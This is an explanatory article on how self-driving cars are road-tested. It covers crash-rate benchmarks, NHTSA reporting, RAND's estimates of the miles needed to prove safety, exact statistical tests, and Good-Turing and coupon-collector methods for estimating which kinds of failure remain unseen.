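# Road testing of self-driving cars: finding failures before deployment, and what test miles can prove

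## What road testing is and what it can measure

Road testing is the stage of a self-driving car's development in which the car drives itself on public streets. A company normally starts with a safety driver, a trained person behind the wheel who watches the system and takes over when needed. If the results satisfy the company, and in some places a regulator too, the car then drives without a safety driver. Companies test on public streets because situations arise there that nobody thought to build into a simulator, and because a count of crashes over a known distance is the most direct evidence available on whether the car is safer than a human driver.

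An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving, with no human supervising. It works within an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours its developer intends it for. Engineers sort driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, of which Levels 2 and 4 matter here. In a Level 2 car, the software steers and controls speed, but a human driver must pay full attention throughout. A Level 4 system does all the driving within its domain and doesn't need a person ready to take over.

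A car's automation level describes what the developer is trying to build, regardless of who is in the driver's seat. A Level 4 prototype under test can look identical from the sidewalk to a customer's Level 2 car. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), issued by the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), counts a prototype as an automated driving system if it is meant to become one, even with a safety driver aboard.

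### How the car drives, and why nobody can check it against a specification

The software's work divides roughly into perception, prediction and planning. Perception software takes signals from cameras, radar and usually lidar (which measures distance by timing laser pulses) and turns them into a list of objects, each with a position, a size, a speed and a label such as "cyclist" or "parked van". Prediction estimates one or more likely paths for each moving object over the next few seconds. Planning compares possible trajectories for the car, weighing collision risk, traffic law, comfort and the route, and sends the best one to the steering and brakes. This cycle repeats many times a second, and errors in one stage carry into the next. For example, if perception treats a van and a person crouching beside it as a single object, prediction gives the person no path and planning leaves no room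 for the person to move.

Perception is almost entirely learned. Engineers train a neural network on very large numbers of labelled images and scans, adjusting its weights until its outputs match the labels. Prediction is also mostly learned, from recordings of how road users moved. Planning varies more. Many systems combine learned parts with hand-written rules, and some developers train a single network that turns sensor signals into a trajectory.

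An engineer can specify what a brake must do (stop a car of a given mass from a given speed within a given distance) and test it against that specification. Nobody can specify in terms of pixels what counts as a pedestrian. A requirement to detect every pedestrian within 50 metres doesn't define what one looks like to a camera, which may see someone in a carnival costume, someone half behind a hedge, or a person on a poster who should not count. Developers use labelled examples to fill that gap. A network can classify every example correctly and still fail on an image unlike any of them, and there is no complete list of images to test it on. Inspecting the program helps little because its behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights. Developers therefore try the system in many situations and infer how it will do in the rest, and the accuracy of that inference depends heavily on where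 the tested situations came from.

### The usual order of tests

The cheapest test is replay, in which engineers feed sensor recordings from earlier drives to new software and look at what it would have done. The other road users in a recording can't react, so if the new software brakes sooner than the recorded car did, the driver behind still behaves as recorded. Simulators use artificial road users that do respond, but the results are only as good as the imitation. On a test track, the car, the brakes and the wet asphalt are real, but somebody has to think of each hazard and stage it. According to the newsletter Understanding Robots, even tens of millions of miles on a private track probably wouldn't tell us very much, because public roads are so much more chaotic.

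The system next drives supervised miles on public roads, with a human responsible for intervening. Driverless miles follow, usually with the company's staff as the first passengers, then selected riders, then the public, and then in new districts and cities. Expanding in steps like this, with a safety decision at each one, is called staged deployment. When a car fails on the street, engineers can also rebuild the scene in simulation and test every later software version on it.

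Companies work toward driverless service in different ways. Understanding Robots describes a tour of San Francisco's robotaxis in 2026, when Zoox, which Amazon owns, was giving free rides there from a storefront to a dozen or so hand-picked destinations. Tesla's service ran from San Jose to Berkeley with a safety driver in every car. Zoox was gathering evidence about easy routes, possibly very easy ones, while Tesla was gathering evidence about a large area with a human ready to take over. Neither kind of evidence makes it easy to predict how a driverless service would perform across a city.

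Some early San Francisco data support that caution. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, a 2024 comparison of crash and mileage records, found that supervised test cars as a group had 15.7 crashes per million miles, close to the 15.5 for human Uber drivers. In driverless pilots, the rate was 14.1 for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and 58.6 for its rival Cruise. The driverless samples were small (about a million miles for Waymo and under half a million for Cruise), and the supervised figure combines several companies, so Cruise's higher rate may not be entirely due to the absence of a safety driver. Still, the supervised average would have underestimated Cruise's driverless crash rate by a factor of nearly four.

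### Finding failures and estimating rates

Road testing has two uses that are easy to confuse. It uncovers failure modes, the distinct ways a system goes wrong, and it provides the counts needed to estimate how often failures happen.

Suppose a car has two faults. It clips parked cars' mirrors in narrow streets about once in 100,000 miles. It also fails to detect a person lying in the road, which would kill someone about once in 100 million miles in the city where it operates. The company drives the car for a million miles and records ten clipped mirrors. That is enough for a usable estimate of the clipping rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 18 per million miles. (If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true rate.) The chance that the lethal fault has appeared even once in those miles is about 1%, so the company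 most likely doesn't know about its car's most dangerous fault.

Suppose an engineer lays a dummy on the test track, and the lethal fault appears on the first afternoon. The company now knows exactly what is wrong, but it still can't say how many deaths the fault would have caused, because that depends on how often people lie in the road, which track tests don't measure. If the fault had happened to kill someone during the million road miles, dividing deaths by miles would have given one death per million miles, a hundred times the true rate.

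Finding faults also makes it harder to measure how safe the car is. When engineers find a fault, they change the software, so the earlier miles were driven by a slightly different car.

Passenger rides are also better at revealing flaws than at measuring crash rates. Understanding Robots reports five robotaxi rides in San Francisco without a major mistake. On the Zoox ride, a portable sign blocked the lane, and the car reversed for about 100 feet to make room to go around it. An experienced driver would presumably have changed lanes earlier. One ride was enough to reveal that habit, but all five together provide almost no evidence about crash rates. According to the newsletter, a passenger should not expect to see a mistake in 10 or even 100 typical rides.

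### From scrapes to deaths

A failure rate needs a definition of failure, and crashes range from a scratched bumper to a death. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) estimates how often human drivers in the United States have crashes of each severity. The researchers work for Waymo, which has an interest in the answer, but they used public crash and mileage data. The table gives their national figures for passenger vehicles on surface streets in 2022. The last column shows how far an automated system with exactly half the human crash rate would have to drive for a four-in-five chance of a statistically significant difference.

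| Outcome of the crash | Human-driven vehicles involved, per million miles | Roughly one in every | Miles needed to show a halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any damage or injury (higher estimate) | 19.8 | 50,000 miles | 1.3 million |
| Reported to police | 4.1 | 240,000 miles | 6.4 million |
| Any injury (corrected for underreporting) | 1.8 | 570,000 miles | 15 million |
| Suspected serious injury or death | 0.11 | 9 million miles | 240 million |
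| Death | 0.018 | 56 million miles | 1.45 billion |

Human drivers have fatal crashes about a thousandth as often as minor scrapes, so comparing a self-driving car with them on deaths takes about a thousand times as much driving as comparing it on scrapes. A modest test fleet can drive far enough to make the comparison for scrapes, but the comparison for deaths takes more driving than most companies will do in years.

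Minor crashes are hard to compare because nobody knows how often human drivers have them. Scanlon and colleagues had to correct the police figures for unreported crashes, and their two corrections differ widely. One, from surveys and insurance records, puts unreported damage-only crashes at 60% and gives a rate of 8.9 crashed vehicles per million miles. The other, from a study of drivers whose cars carried cameras and sensors, puts them at 84% and gives the 19.8 in the table. An automated car with 12 minor crashes per million miles would be worse than human drivers under the first correction and better under the second. Scanlon and colleagues recommend comparing more severe outcomes, which police and companies record more consistently. For these outcomes, the human benchmark, meaning the rate for human drivers on comparable roads, is more trustworthy, but the automated fleet has few events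 to compare with it.

Even for deaths, the benchmark depends on what is counted. According to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), 39,254 people died on US roads that year in 36,297 crashes, over 3.29 trillion miles of driving. That makes 1.2 deaths, or 1.1 fatal crashes, per 100 million miles. The rate of vehicles involved in fatal crashes is about 1.7 per 100 million miles, based on NHTSA's count of 55,620 drivers, as republished by the National Safety Council, a nonprofit. The vehicle rate is the right comparison for a robotaxi fleet, because the fleet's record includes every crash involving one of its cars, and a crash between two human drivers likewise belongs on both their records. Scanlon and colleagues list several published studies that used the crash rate for humans, which made human drivers look better than they are. In police-reported crashes of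 all kinds, the vehicle rate is 78% higher than the crash rate.

The human benchmark also depends on place and time. San Francisco's human drivers have more than three times the national rate of injury crashes on surface streets, so a national benchmark would make a San Francisco fleet look less safe than a local one would. *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (Potter) reports that deaths per 100 million miles fell to 1.10 in 2025 and 1.02 in the first half of 2026, so a comparison with the drivers of 2022 somewhat overstates how well self-driving cars do against current drivers.

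### What American companies must report

Crash counts for self-driving cars in the United States come mainly from the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021. It requires named companies to report any crash on a public road if an automated driving system was engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. They have five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle needs towing. They report less serious crashes monthly.

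Until June 2025, a crash that caused any damage was counted. Now the damage must be likely to exceed $1,000, unless the self-driving car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. If another driver tapped a waiting robotaxi and left a $400 scratch, the crash would have been counted in 2024 but would not be in 2026. Some of the improvement in the counts across that date will therefore come from the rule change rather than from safer driving.

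NHTSA designed its crash-reporting order to find failures by spotting patterns that may point to a safety defect, according to *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, the agency's request to extend the scheme. A single detailed report can also point to a defect, but the crash reports leave out dangerous manoeuvres that hit nobody. The order doesn't require the data needed to estimate crash rates. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies need not disclose how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel.

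In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, judged that only 22% of 736 crashes from the 2021–2024 reports were serious enough for an ordinary driver to have reported them to the police. Of these more serious crashes, 89 involved Waymo, 50 Cruise and 10 Zoox. Waymo may have had the most crashes because it drove the most miles. The institute could work out a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

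*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types in driverless and human driving. This doesn't require mileage data, so the paper can cover every company that files reports. But a type of crash can become a smaller share of the total either because it became rarer or because other types became more common, and the mix alone isn't enough to determine which happened.

Compulsory mileage reports would fix that, but another problem would remain. The best data on whether a driverless car is safe enough for a whole city come from running it without a driver all over a city, and people reasonably want the data before allowing that. *Understanding Robots* calls this a chicken-and-egg problem and treats limited routes and safety drivers as stepping stones. In practice, developers have to justify each stage with evidence from the previous one, which does not fully apply to the new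 conditions.

Reductions in deaths take the most miles to confirm. By July 2026, Waymo had driven more than 270 million driverless miles. Based on national crash rates from Scanlon and colleagues, that is about enough to confirm a 50% reduction in serious-injury crashes. Confirming a 90% reduction in fatal crashes would take about 340 million miles.

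## RAND's calculation of the miles needed to prove safety

From 2009 to 2015, the Google project that later became Waymo drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Its cars had 11 crashes, two of which caused injuries and none of which were fatal. Researchers who compared this record with human driving could not draw conclusions about injuries or deaths because the distance was too short. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the nonprofit RAND Corporation, calculated how many miles would be enough.

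RAND used US drivers in 2013 as its human benchmark. That year there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven. To convert miles into years, RAND imagined a fleet of 100 test cars, more than any company had at the time, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Such a fleet would cover about 22 million miles a year.

### Driving without a death

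The simplest test is to drive until the absence of deaths can no longer be put down to luck. Let R be the probability that a car gets through one mile without a fatal failure. The probability that it gets through n miles is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. Suppose the car is exactly as dangerous as human drivers. Then Rⁿ is its chance of a clean record by luck alone, and the testers want that chance to be small. If they want confidence C, they set Rⁿ equal to 1 − C and solve for the distance:

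n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, R is 0.9999999891 and its logarithm is about −0.0000000109. For 95% confidence, the number to divide by that logarithm is ln(0.05), or −2.996. The result is 275 million miles, which the 100 cars would take 12.5 years to drive. A shortcut is to divide 3 by the failure rate. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman uses it to estimate that a rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles requires about 300 million miles of driving.

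The 95% confidence level means that a car no safer than human drivers would pass this test at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that the car is safe. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components. Using that level here would cut the distance to 64 million miles, but a car no safer than human drivers could then pass half the time.

A car that is safer than human drivers could also easily fail the test, since a single death ends it. A car with 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers has only a 9% chance of covering 275 million miles without one. Even with 80% fewer, its chance is 55%.

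The distance drops to 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Those are short distances for a test fleet, but it would have to cover them without an injury or reported crash.

### Measuring the rate

Real fleets crash, so the next calculation allows for failures and shows how precisely their rate can be measured over a given distance. If x deaths occur in n miles, the estimated rate is x/n. Counts of rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, in which the typical random error is the square root of the count. The typical error is therefore 10 deaths, or 10%, when the count is 100, and 2 deaths, or 50%, when the count is four.

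A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 typical errors to each side. To get within a fraction δ of the true rate λ, the testers therefore need (1.96/δ)² failures, and the distance is

n = (1.96/δ)² / λ

Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires observing 96 deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths would be expected over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the 100 cars 400 years to drive. The same precision requires 125 million miles for injuries and 51 million for reported crashes. The distance is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so a car that fails half as often must drive twice as far for the same precision.

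### Showing that the car is better than human drivers

A regulator may not need the exact rate if it can be confident that the rate is lower than the human one. Call the human rate H and the car's true rate λ. Kalra and Paddock use

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

With the 1.645, a car that is only as good as human drivers has at most a 5% chance of being declared better. The 0.842 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For a car with 20% fewer deaths, λ is 0.872 per 100 million miles and the required distance is 11.3 billion miles, or 518 years. Without the 0.842, the distance falls to 5 billion miles, but a fleet that is 20% better then has only a 50% chance of demonstrating it. With 80% power, demonstrating a 20% improvement takes 161 million miles for injuries and 65 million for reported crashes.

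A smaller improvement over human drivers takes many more miles to prove. If the car's death rate is lower than theirs by a fraction A, the required distance is proportional to (1 − A)/A². The table shows the distances for deaths. Its last column replaces RAND's approximation with an exact calculation.

| Fewer deaths than human drivers | Miles by RAND's formula | Deaths expected in those miles | Miles by an exact Poisson test |
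|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 215 billion | 2,200 | 220 billion |
| 20% | 11.3 billion | 99 | 13 billion |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 6 | 1.8 billion |
| 80% | 177 million | 0.4 | 578 million |
| 90% | 70 million | 0.08 | 435 million |

The two methods roughly agree for small improvements but not for large ones. RAND's formula replaces the Poisson distribution with a bell curve, a substitution Kalra and Paddock recommend only when more than 30 failures are expected. By their formula, the expected number of deaths falls below 30 once the improvement exceeds about 31%.

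For a car with a death rate 80% below that of human drivers, the formula gives a distance too short to prove the car is safer. The car's rate is 0.218 deaths per 100 million miles, so the distance is 0.00000000218 × (2.487 / 0.00000000872)², or 177 million miles. The expected number of deaths over that distance is 0.39, so the most likely result is none. But a fleet no safer than human drivers would have 1.93 expected deaths and an e^(−1.93), or 14%, chance of having none, so even a record of no deaths would not meet the 5% standard. The formula misses this because it uses a bell curve, with a margin of error based on the square root of the observed number of deaths. When there are no deaths, that margin is zero however short the drive, so the formula gives a required distance of zero miles for a car that never kills anyone.

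Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, set out the exact test. The testers first choose the largest number of deaths, k, with which the fleet can still pass. They then choose a distance at which a fleet no safer than human drivers would have k or fewer deaths at most 5% of the time. If m is the number of deaths expected at the human rate over that distance, the condition is

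e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + … + mᵏ/k!) ≤ 0.05

With no deaths allowed, m is 2.996 and the distance is 275 million miles. ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards from vehicle systems that behave dangerously without having broken down, also uses this version. Allowing one death raises m to 4.744 and the distance to 435 million miles. A car with 80% fewer deaths would then have a 75% chance of passing.

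If the test allows two deaths, m is 6.296, since e^(−6.296) × (1 + 6.296 + 19.82) is 0.05. Dividing 6.296 by the human rate gives 578 million miles. Cars with a death rate 80% below the human rate would average 1.26 deaths over that distance, and their chance of having two or fewer is e^(−1.26) × (1 + 1.26 + 0.79), or 87%. This two-death test is the shortest exact test with at least 80% power, and it is more than three times as long as the one RAND's formula gives.

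The testers have to fix k and the distance in advance. If a third death occurs, they can't keep driving to try to bring the average back down. Betschinske and colleagues point out that extending a failed test raises the chance of passing a bad system above the stated 5%.

A less demanding standard would require fewer test miles. Kalra and Paddock mention a test of non-inferiority, which shows only that a car is not worse than human drivers by more than an agreed margin. If society would accept up to 20% more deaths and the car in fact causes 20% fewer, the gap between the accepted and actual rates is twice as wide as before. This cuts the required distance by a factor of four, from 11.3 billion miles to about 2.8 billion.

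### What the formulas take for granted

All these distances are based on a constant failure rate. Variation between day and night matters little if the mix of hours stays the same, because the test then measures the average rate. A trend is more serious, because the average overstates the cars' current failure rate if they improve during the test and understates it if they move into harder traffic.

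The formulas also treat each mile as independent. Cars in a fleet run the same software, so one fault could cause several crashes in a day. If deaths always came in pairs, 96 deaths would provide only as much information as 48 separate events, and the required distances would double, to 550 million miles for the death-free test. Anyone who used the ordinary formula would be overconfident.

The calculation also assumes that the software doesn't change. Koopman (2025), in a mailing-list post on *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, puts this first among his objections to it. Waymo has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. If a fleet of that size updated its software weekly and restarted its count each time, each version would drive only about 1.5% of the 275 million miles. Waymo instead pools the miles of all its releases, partly because each release alone would have too few for a statistical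 comparison. The pooled rate describes the fleet's past driving, and a bad new release could be much more dangerous.

Where and when the cars drive matters as much as how far. In 2016, a colleague of the software engineer Martyn Thomas remarked that a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. Thomas added, in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, that the cars would have to meet the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers. Suppose a car causes 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles in dry weather and 5 in heavy rain, and a tenth of ordinary driving is in heavy rain. With more miles, a test in dry weather would give an estimate closer to 0.5, but the rate in ordinary driving would be 0.95.

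Finally, the calculation treats the human rate as known. Kalra and Paddock admit that it is uncertain, because one year's figures are only a sample, many injuries and crashes go unreported, and human driving changes. They say that allowing for this uncertainty would make the distances longer. The US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A fleet could have shown that it was safer than the drivers of 1994 by driving 173 million miles without a death.

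Sampling error in the human crash rate is probably the smallest of these problems. Waymo compared its record of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles with varying numbers of human-driven miles. Above 100 million human miles, the confidence interval barely changed. Deaths are rarer than airbag crashes, so estimating their rate takes a larger human sample, but more than 30,000 occur nationwide each year.

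Differences in what is counted have a larger effect. For the first half of 2025, NHTSA estimated 1.06 deaths per 100 million miles. Claims Journal's *Traffic Fatalities Down in First Half of 2025* (2025) gives the National Safety Council's estimate as 1.15. The death-free distance is 283 million miles using NHTSA's rate and 260 million using the Council's. RAND counted deaths. Counting vehicles in fatal crashes instead, at about 1.7 per 100 million miles, reduces the distance to about 176 million miles. This is one reason the distances based on Scanlon and colleagues' crash rates are shorter than those from the exact test here.

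Comparing a fleet with safer human drivers can instead increase the distance required. Koopman notes that robotaxis are new cars, which are much safer than the average vehicle, which is 12 years old. If human drivers in new cars had half the average death rate, a fleet would need to drive twice as far to show that it matched them. He also warns that companies have an incentive to pick a baseline that makes their cars look safer, for instance by comparing their record in easy driving conditions with a human average that includes dangerous ones.

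### The same argument about aircraft software

The core of RAND's argument was more than 20 years old. Engineers had already faced the same problem with software that controls aircraft, which was commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), who worked at NASA, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Running one copy until it failed would take 1.1 million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

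They then looked for shortcuts, such as recording how the failure rate falls as programmers remove faults and extrapolating the trend. In data from one experimental program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 faults before the program was reliable enough. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Another approach was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and they fail independently, two will rarely fail together. But in an experiment with 27 versions and a million test inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Proving that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as proving the whole system reliable. A car with separate camera and lidar perception has a similar problem because both could fail on the same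 strange object. Betschinske and colleagues accept redundancy as a way to cut test driving only if engineers can show that the channels don't share failure modes or can account for the overlap.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should expect after a long run without failures. An observer who starts with no opinion about the software, and sees it run for a time t₀ without failing, should put the chance of a further time t without failure at

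t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so after 275 million miles without a death, this observer would give only even odds that the next 275 million would also be free of deaths. A more optimistic estimate would need other grounds, such as evidence about the design. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives an example in which such prior evidence reduces RAND's 275 million miles to 69 million.

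Littlewood and Strigini also showed why finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. Frequent faults show up early, and the rare ones that remain take longer to find. In tests of a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew nearly 12-fold from the 40th failure to the 130th, but the estimated time between failures grew only 3.6-fold. A fix can also introduce a new fault worse than the old one.

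Cars are an easier case than aircraft, though. At RAND's 25 miles per hour, human driving results in one death about every 3.7 million hours. The requirement in Butler and Finelli's example is about 2,700 times stricter. Human driving even falls a little short of their threshold for what they called ultrareliability, one failure in 10 million hours. A robotaxi company can also run thousands of copies at once and charge passengers for the rides, which makes long tests more affordable than they were for flight computers.

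### The forecast and the fleets of 2026

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety". Even with simulation, staged scenarios and other methods, they expected uncertainty to remain when the cars went on sale. They therefore said pilot studies might be essential before widespread use, with liability shared among developers, insurers, government and consumers. They also wanted adaptive regulation, which requires new evidence to be gathered and schedules reviews at which regulators can change the safety requirements.

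RAND's time estimates now look far too long for the largest fleet. Waymo's total stood at just over 220 million driverless miles at the end of March 2026 and grew by about 50 million in the next three months, more than twice what RAND's imagined fleet would drive in a year. At this pace, the total would pass 578 million miles around the start of 2028, but showing a 20% reduction in deaths would still take more than half a century.

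The mileage problem is largely solved for injuries. RAND's warning about impractical distances for injuries applied to cars less than about 25% better than human drivers, and Waymo's improvement appears to be much larger. Showing 80% fewer injuries in the exact test takes only about 8 million miles on RAND's benchmark. The IIHS study covered about 50 million driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, where Waymo had driven less, it found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, which shows how much weaker the evidence becomes when one city is considered alone.

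Waymo's total is close to the 275 million miles RAND calculated for deaths, but RAND's figure applies to one unchanged system with no deaths. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles in its service areas for a statistically significant result on fatalities.

RAND's central claim, that companies could not gather this evidence before releasing the cars, has held up. Waymo got its miles by running a taxi service, which is closer to the pilot studies RAND recommended than to a test completed before release. A new company with 100 cars would still need 12.5 years of driving without a death, or about 26 years to show an 80% reduction with the exact test.

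## Estimating how many kinds of failure remain unseen

RAND's formulas count failures without grouping them by cause. Engineers deciding what to fix need to know about kinds of failure, including kinds that haven't happened yet. They can't list those, but they can treat their log of unusual events as a sample of the events that occur on the road and estimate how much the sample has missed. Ecologists use similar statistics to estimate how many species a survey missed.

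### Light and heavy tails

An edge case is an unusual situation that a system's designers and training data covered poorly or not at all. In a talk at a NASA workshop, *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), Koopman asked how much a billion miles of testing would improve a car that meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. The answer depends on how many kinds of surprise exist.

Suppose there are 100 kinds of failure, each occurring about once in 100 million miles. The car would meet each kind about ten times during the test. The chance of missing any particular kind is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, so the engineers would almost certainly see all 100 and could fix them.

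Now suppose there are 100,000 kinds, each turning up once in 100 billion miles. The car would still meet a surprise every million miles, but the test would reveal only about 1,000 of the kinds. After the engineers fixed all 1,000, the car would meet a surprise every 1.01 million miles, which is hardly any better.

Statisticians say a distribution has a heavy tail when many rare kinds of event together make up a large share of the total, even though each kind contributes little. With a light tail, a manageable number of kinds accounts for nearly all events, so testing soon finds most of them. Real roads presumably have both common and rare kinds of surprise. If each caused half the surprises in Koopman's example, the first billion miles of testing and fixing would double the distance between surprises to about 2 million miles, but the next billion would add only 1%.

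Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on the 2018 slide, and nobody has settled how heavy the tail is. One reason to expect a heavy tail is that ordinary things combine in so many ways. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. The car should stop and then go if the pole is fixed in the ground, but if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any good training set includes people, poles and stop signs, but it may not include this combination.

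The arithmetic is too pessimistic if one fix covers many kinds of failure. Koopman's team once found that a perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones. Training it on yellow clothing might help it detect people in both raincoats and safety vests. Koopman's post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) accepts that generalising from observed events to whole classes will help, but argues that a car must also detect when a situation is new and stay safe anyway. A fix may also fail in the case that prompted it, as Waymo's repeated failures around stopped school buses suggest.

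### The Good-Turing estimate

Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good found a way to estimate the unseen share while trying to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). In *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024), the problem takes the form of an urn. Someone draws coloured balls, puts each one back, and wants to know the chance that the next ball will have a new colour. *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015) gives the estimate as

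chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ N₁ / n

where n is the number of events so far and N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

This works because an event that is the only one of its kind in the log would have been new had it come last, and exactly N₁ of the n events are like this. A kind with probability p appears exactly once in n events with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives the chance that the kind is absent from the first n − 1 events and occurs in the nth. Summing over all kinds shows that the average of N₁/n equals the chance that the nth event is new.

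Suppose a company has logged 1,000 unusual events, and 40 kinds appear only once. The chance that the next unusual event is of a new kind is about 40/1,000, or 4%. A count of 40 has a random error of at least about six, so the true figure could easily be 3% or 5%. If the cars meet an unusual event every 1,000 miles, they meet a new kind about every 25,000 miles. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's has, would at first meet about 160 new kinds a week.

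Engineers can also use the estimate to tell Koopman's two cases apart long before the billion miles are over. After 100 million miles, they would have logged about 100 surprises. If there were 100 kinds of surprise, about 37 of them would have appeared exactly once, giving an estimate of about 37%. If there were 100,000 kinds, almost every surprise would be the only one of its kind so far, and the estimate would be close to 100%.

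This estimate works only if the engineers keep logging situations that the software has learned to handle. If they log only failures and fix each kind the first time it occurs, no kind will appear twice in the log, and the estimate will stay at 100% however safe the car becomes.

Very different sets of unseen kinds could add up to the same 4%. There might be 40 kinds that each account for one unusual event in 1,000, or 40,000 that each account for one in a million. Another 1,000 unusual events would reveal about 63% of the 40 kinds but only 0.1% of the 40,000.

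The formula also doesn't account for harm. The estimate would be 4% whether the unseen kinds were all harmless or one of them could kill someone. It covers only logged events. If the perception software fails to detect a person lying beside the lane, the car may record an uneventful drive. And the estimate is valid only if the next event comes from the same mix of conditions as the earlier ones, which stops being true when the company starts driving in a city with snow.

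One sighting may not be enough to train a network, so engineers may also want to estimate how likely they are to meet kinds they have barely seen. The general Good-Turing formula gives this estimate. If 25 kinds have appeared exactly twice in 1,000 events, the chance that the next event belongs to a kind seen only once is about 2 × 25/1,000, or 5%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) develops this idea for machine-learning systems in general, using a minimum number of examples per situation. According to the paper, researchers have studied unseen events widely in statistics and language modelling but have seldom connected them to the risks of deploying machine-learning systems.

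### When is a list of scenarios complete?

In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) asked when a company has recorded enough driving to stop looking for new types of scenario, such as a lane change or another car cutting in. They used the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many football stickers someone must collect, on average, to complete an album when some stickers are rarer than others.

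Researchers add one imaginary, undiscovered type to the list and give it a probability. A computer then draws scenarios at random until every type on the list has appeared, and repeats this many times. The estimate is the number of scenarios that is enough to find every type in, say, 95% of the runs. If the missing type makes up one scenario in 1,000, the estimate is usually about 3,000. RAND's calculation uses the same rule of dividing 3 by the rate.

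In one invented example, a company has recorded 50,000 motorway scenarios of 45 types. To be 99% confident of finding a type that makes up one scenario in 10,000, it needs 46,561 scenarios, so it can stop recording. For a type that makes up one in 100,000, it needs 512,982 and must keep recording. Hauer and colleagues describe the first result as a 99% probability that no such type exists. Strictly, it means that if such a type existed, at least 99% of collections this large would include it.

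A type that makes up one in 100,000 scenarios still isn't very rare. If a scenario takes up a tenth of a mile, that type occurs about every 10,000 miles, and the list could still lack one that makes up one in a million. The method also assumes that scenarios are independent and that the recordings come from the right places. Hauer and colleagues point out that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains.

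The result also depends on how engineers sort events into types. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, using three-second drone recordings of German motorway traffic. They trained a neural network to sort the same recordings into 64, 128 or 253 categories, then applied the coupon-collector method. The table compares their results with some from Hauer and colleagues, all at 95% confidence.

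| Data | Types | Scenarios needed if the missing type is 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hauer, invented motorway | 15 | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| Hauer, invented motorway | 45 | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| Hauer, invented city | 30 | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |
| Roßberg, recorded motorway | 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| Roßberg, recorded motorway | 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
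| Roßberg, recorded motorway | 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

If a missing type occurs once in 1,000 recordings, going from 64 to 128 categories raises the number of recordings needed nearly eightfold. The training set's 9,841 recordings are therefore enough with 64 categories but far too few with 128, even though the traffic is the same.

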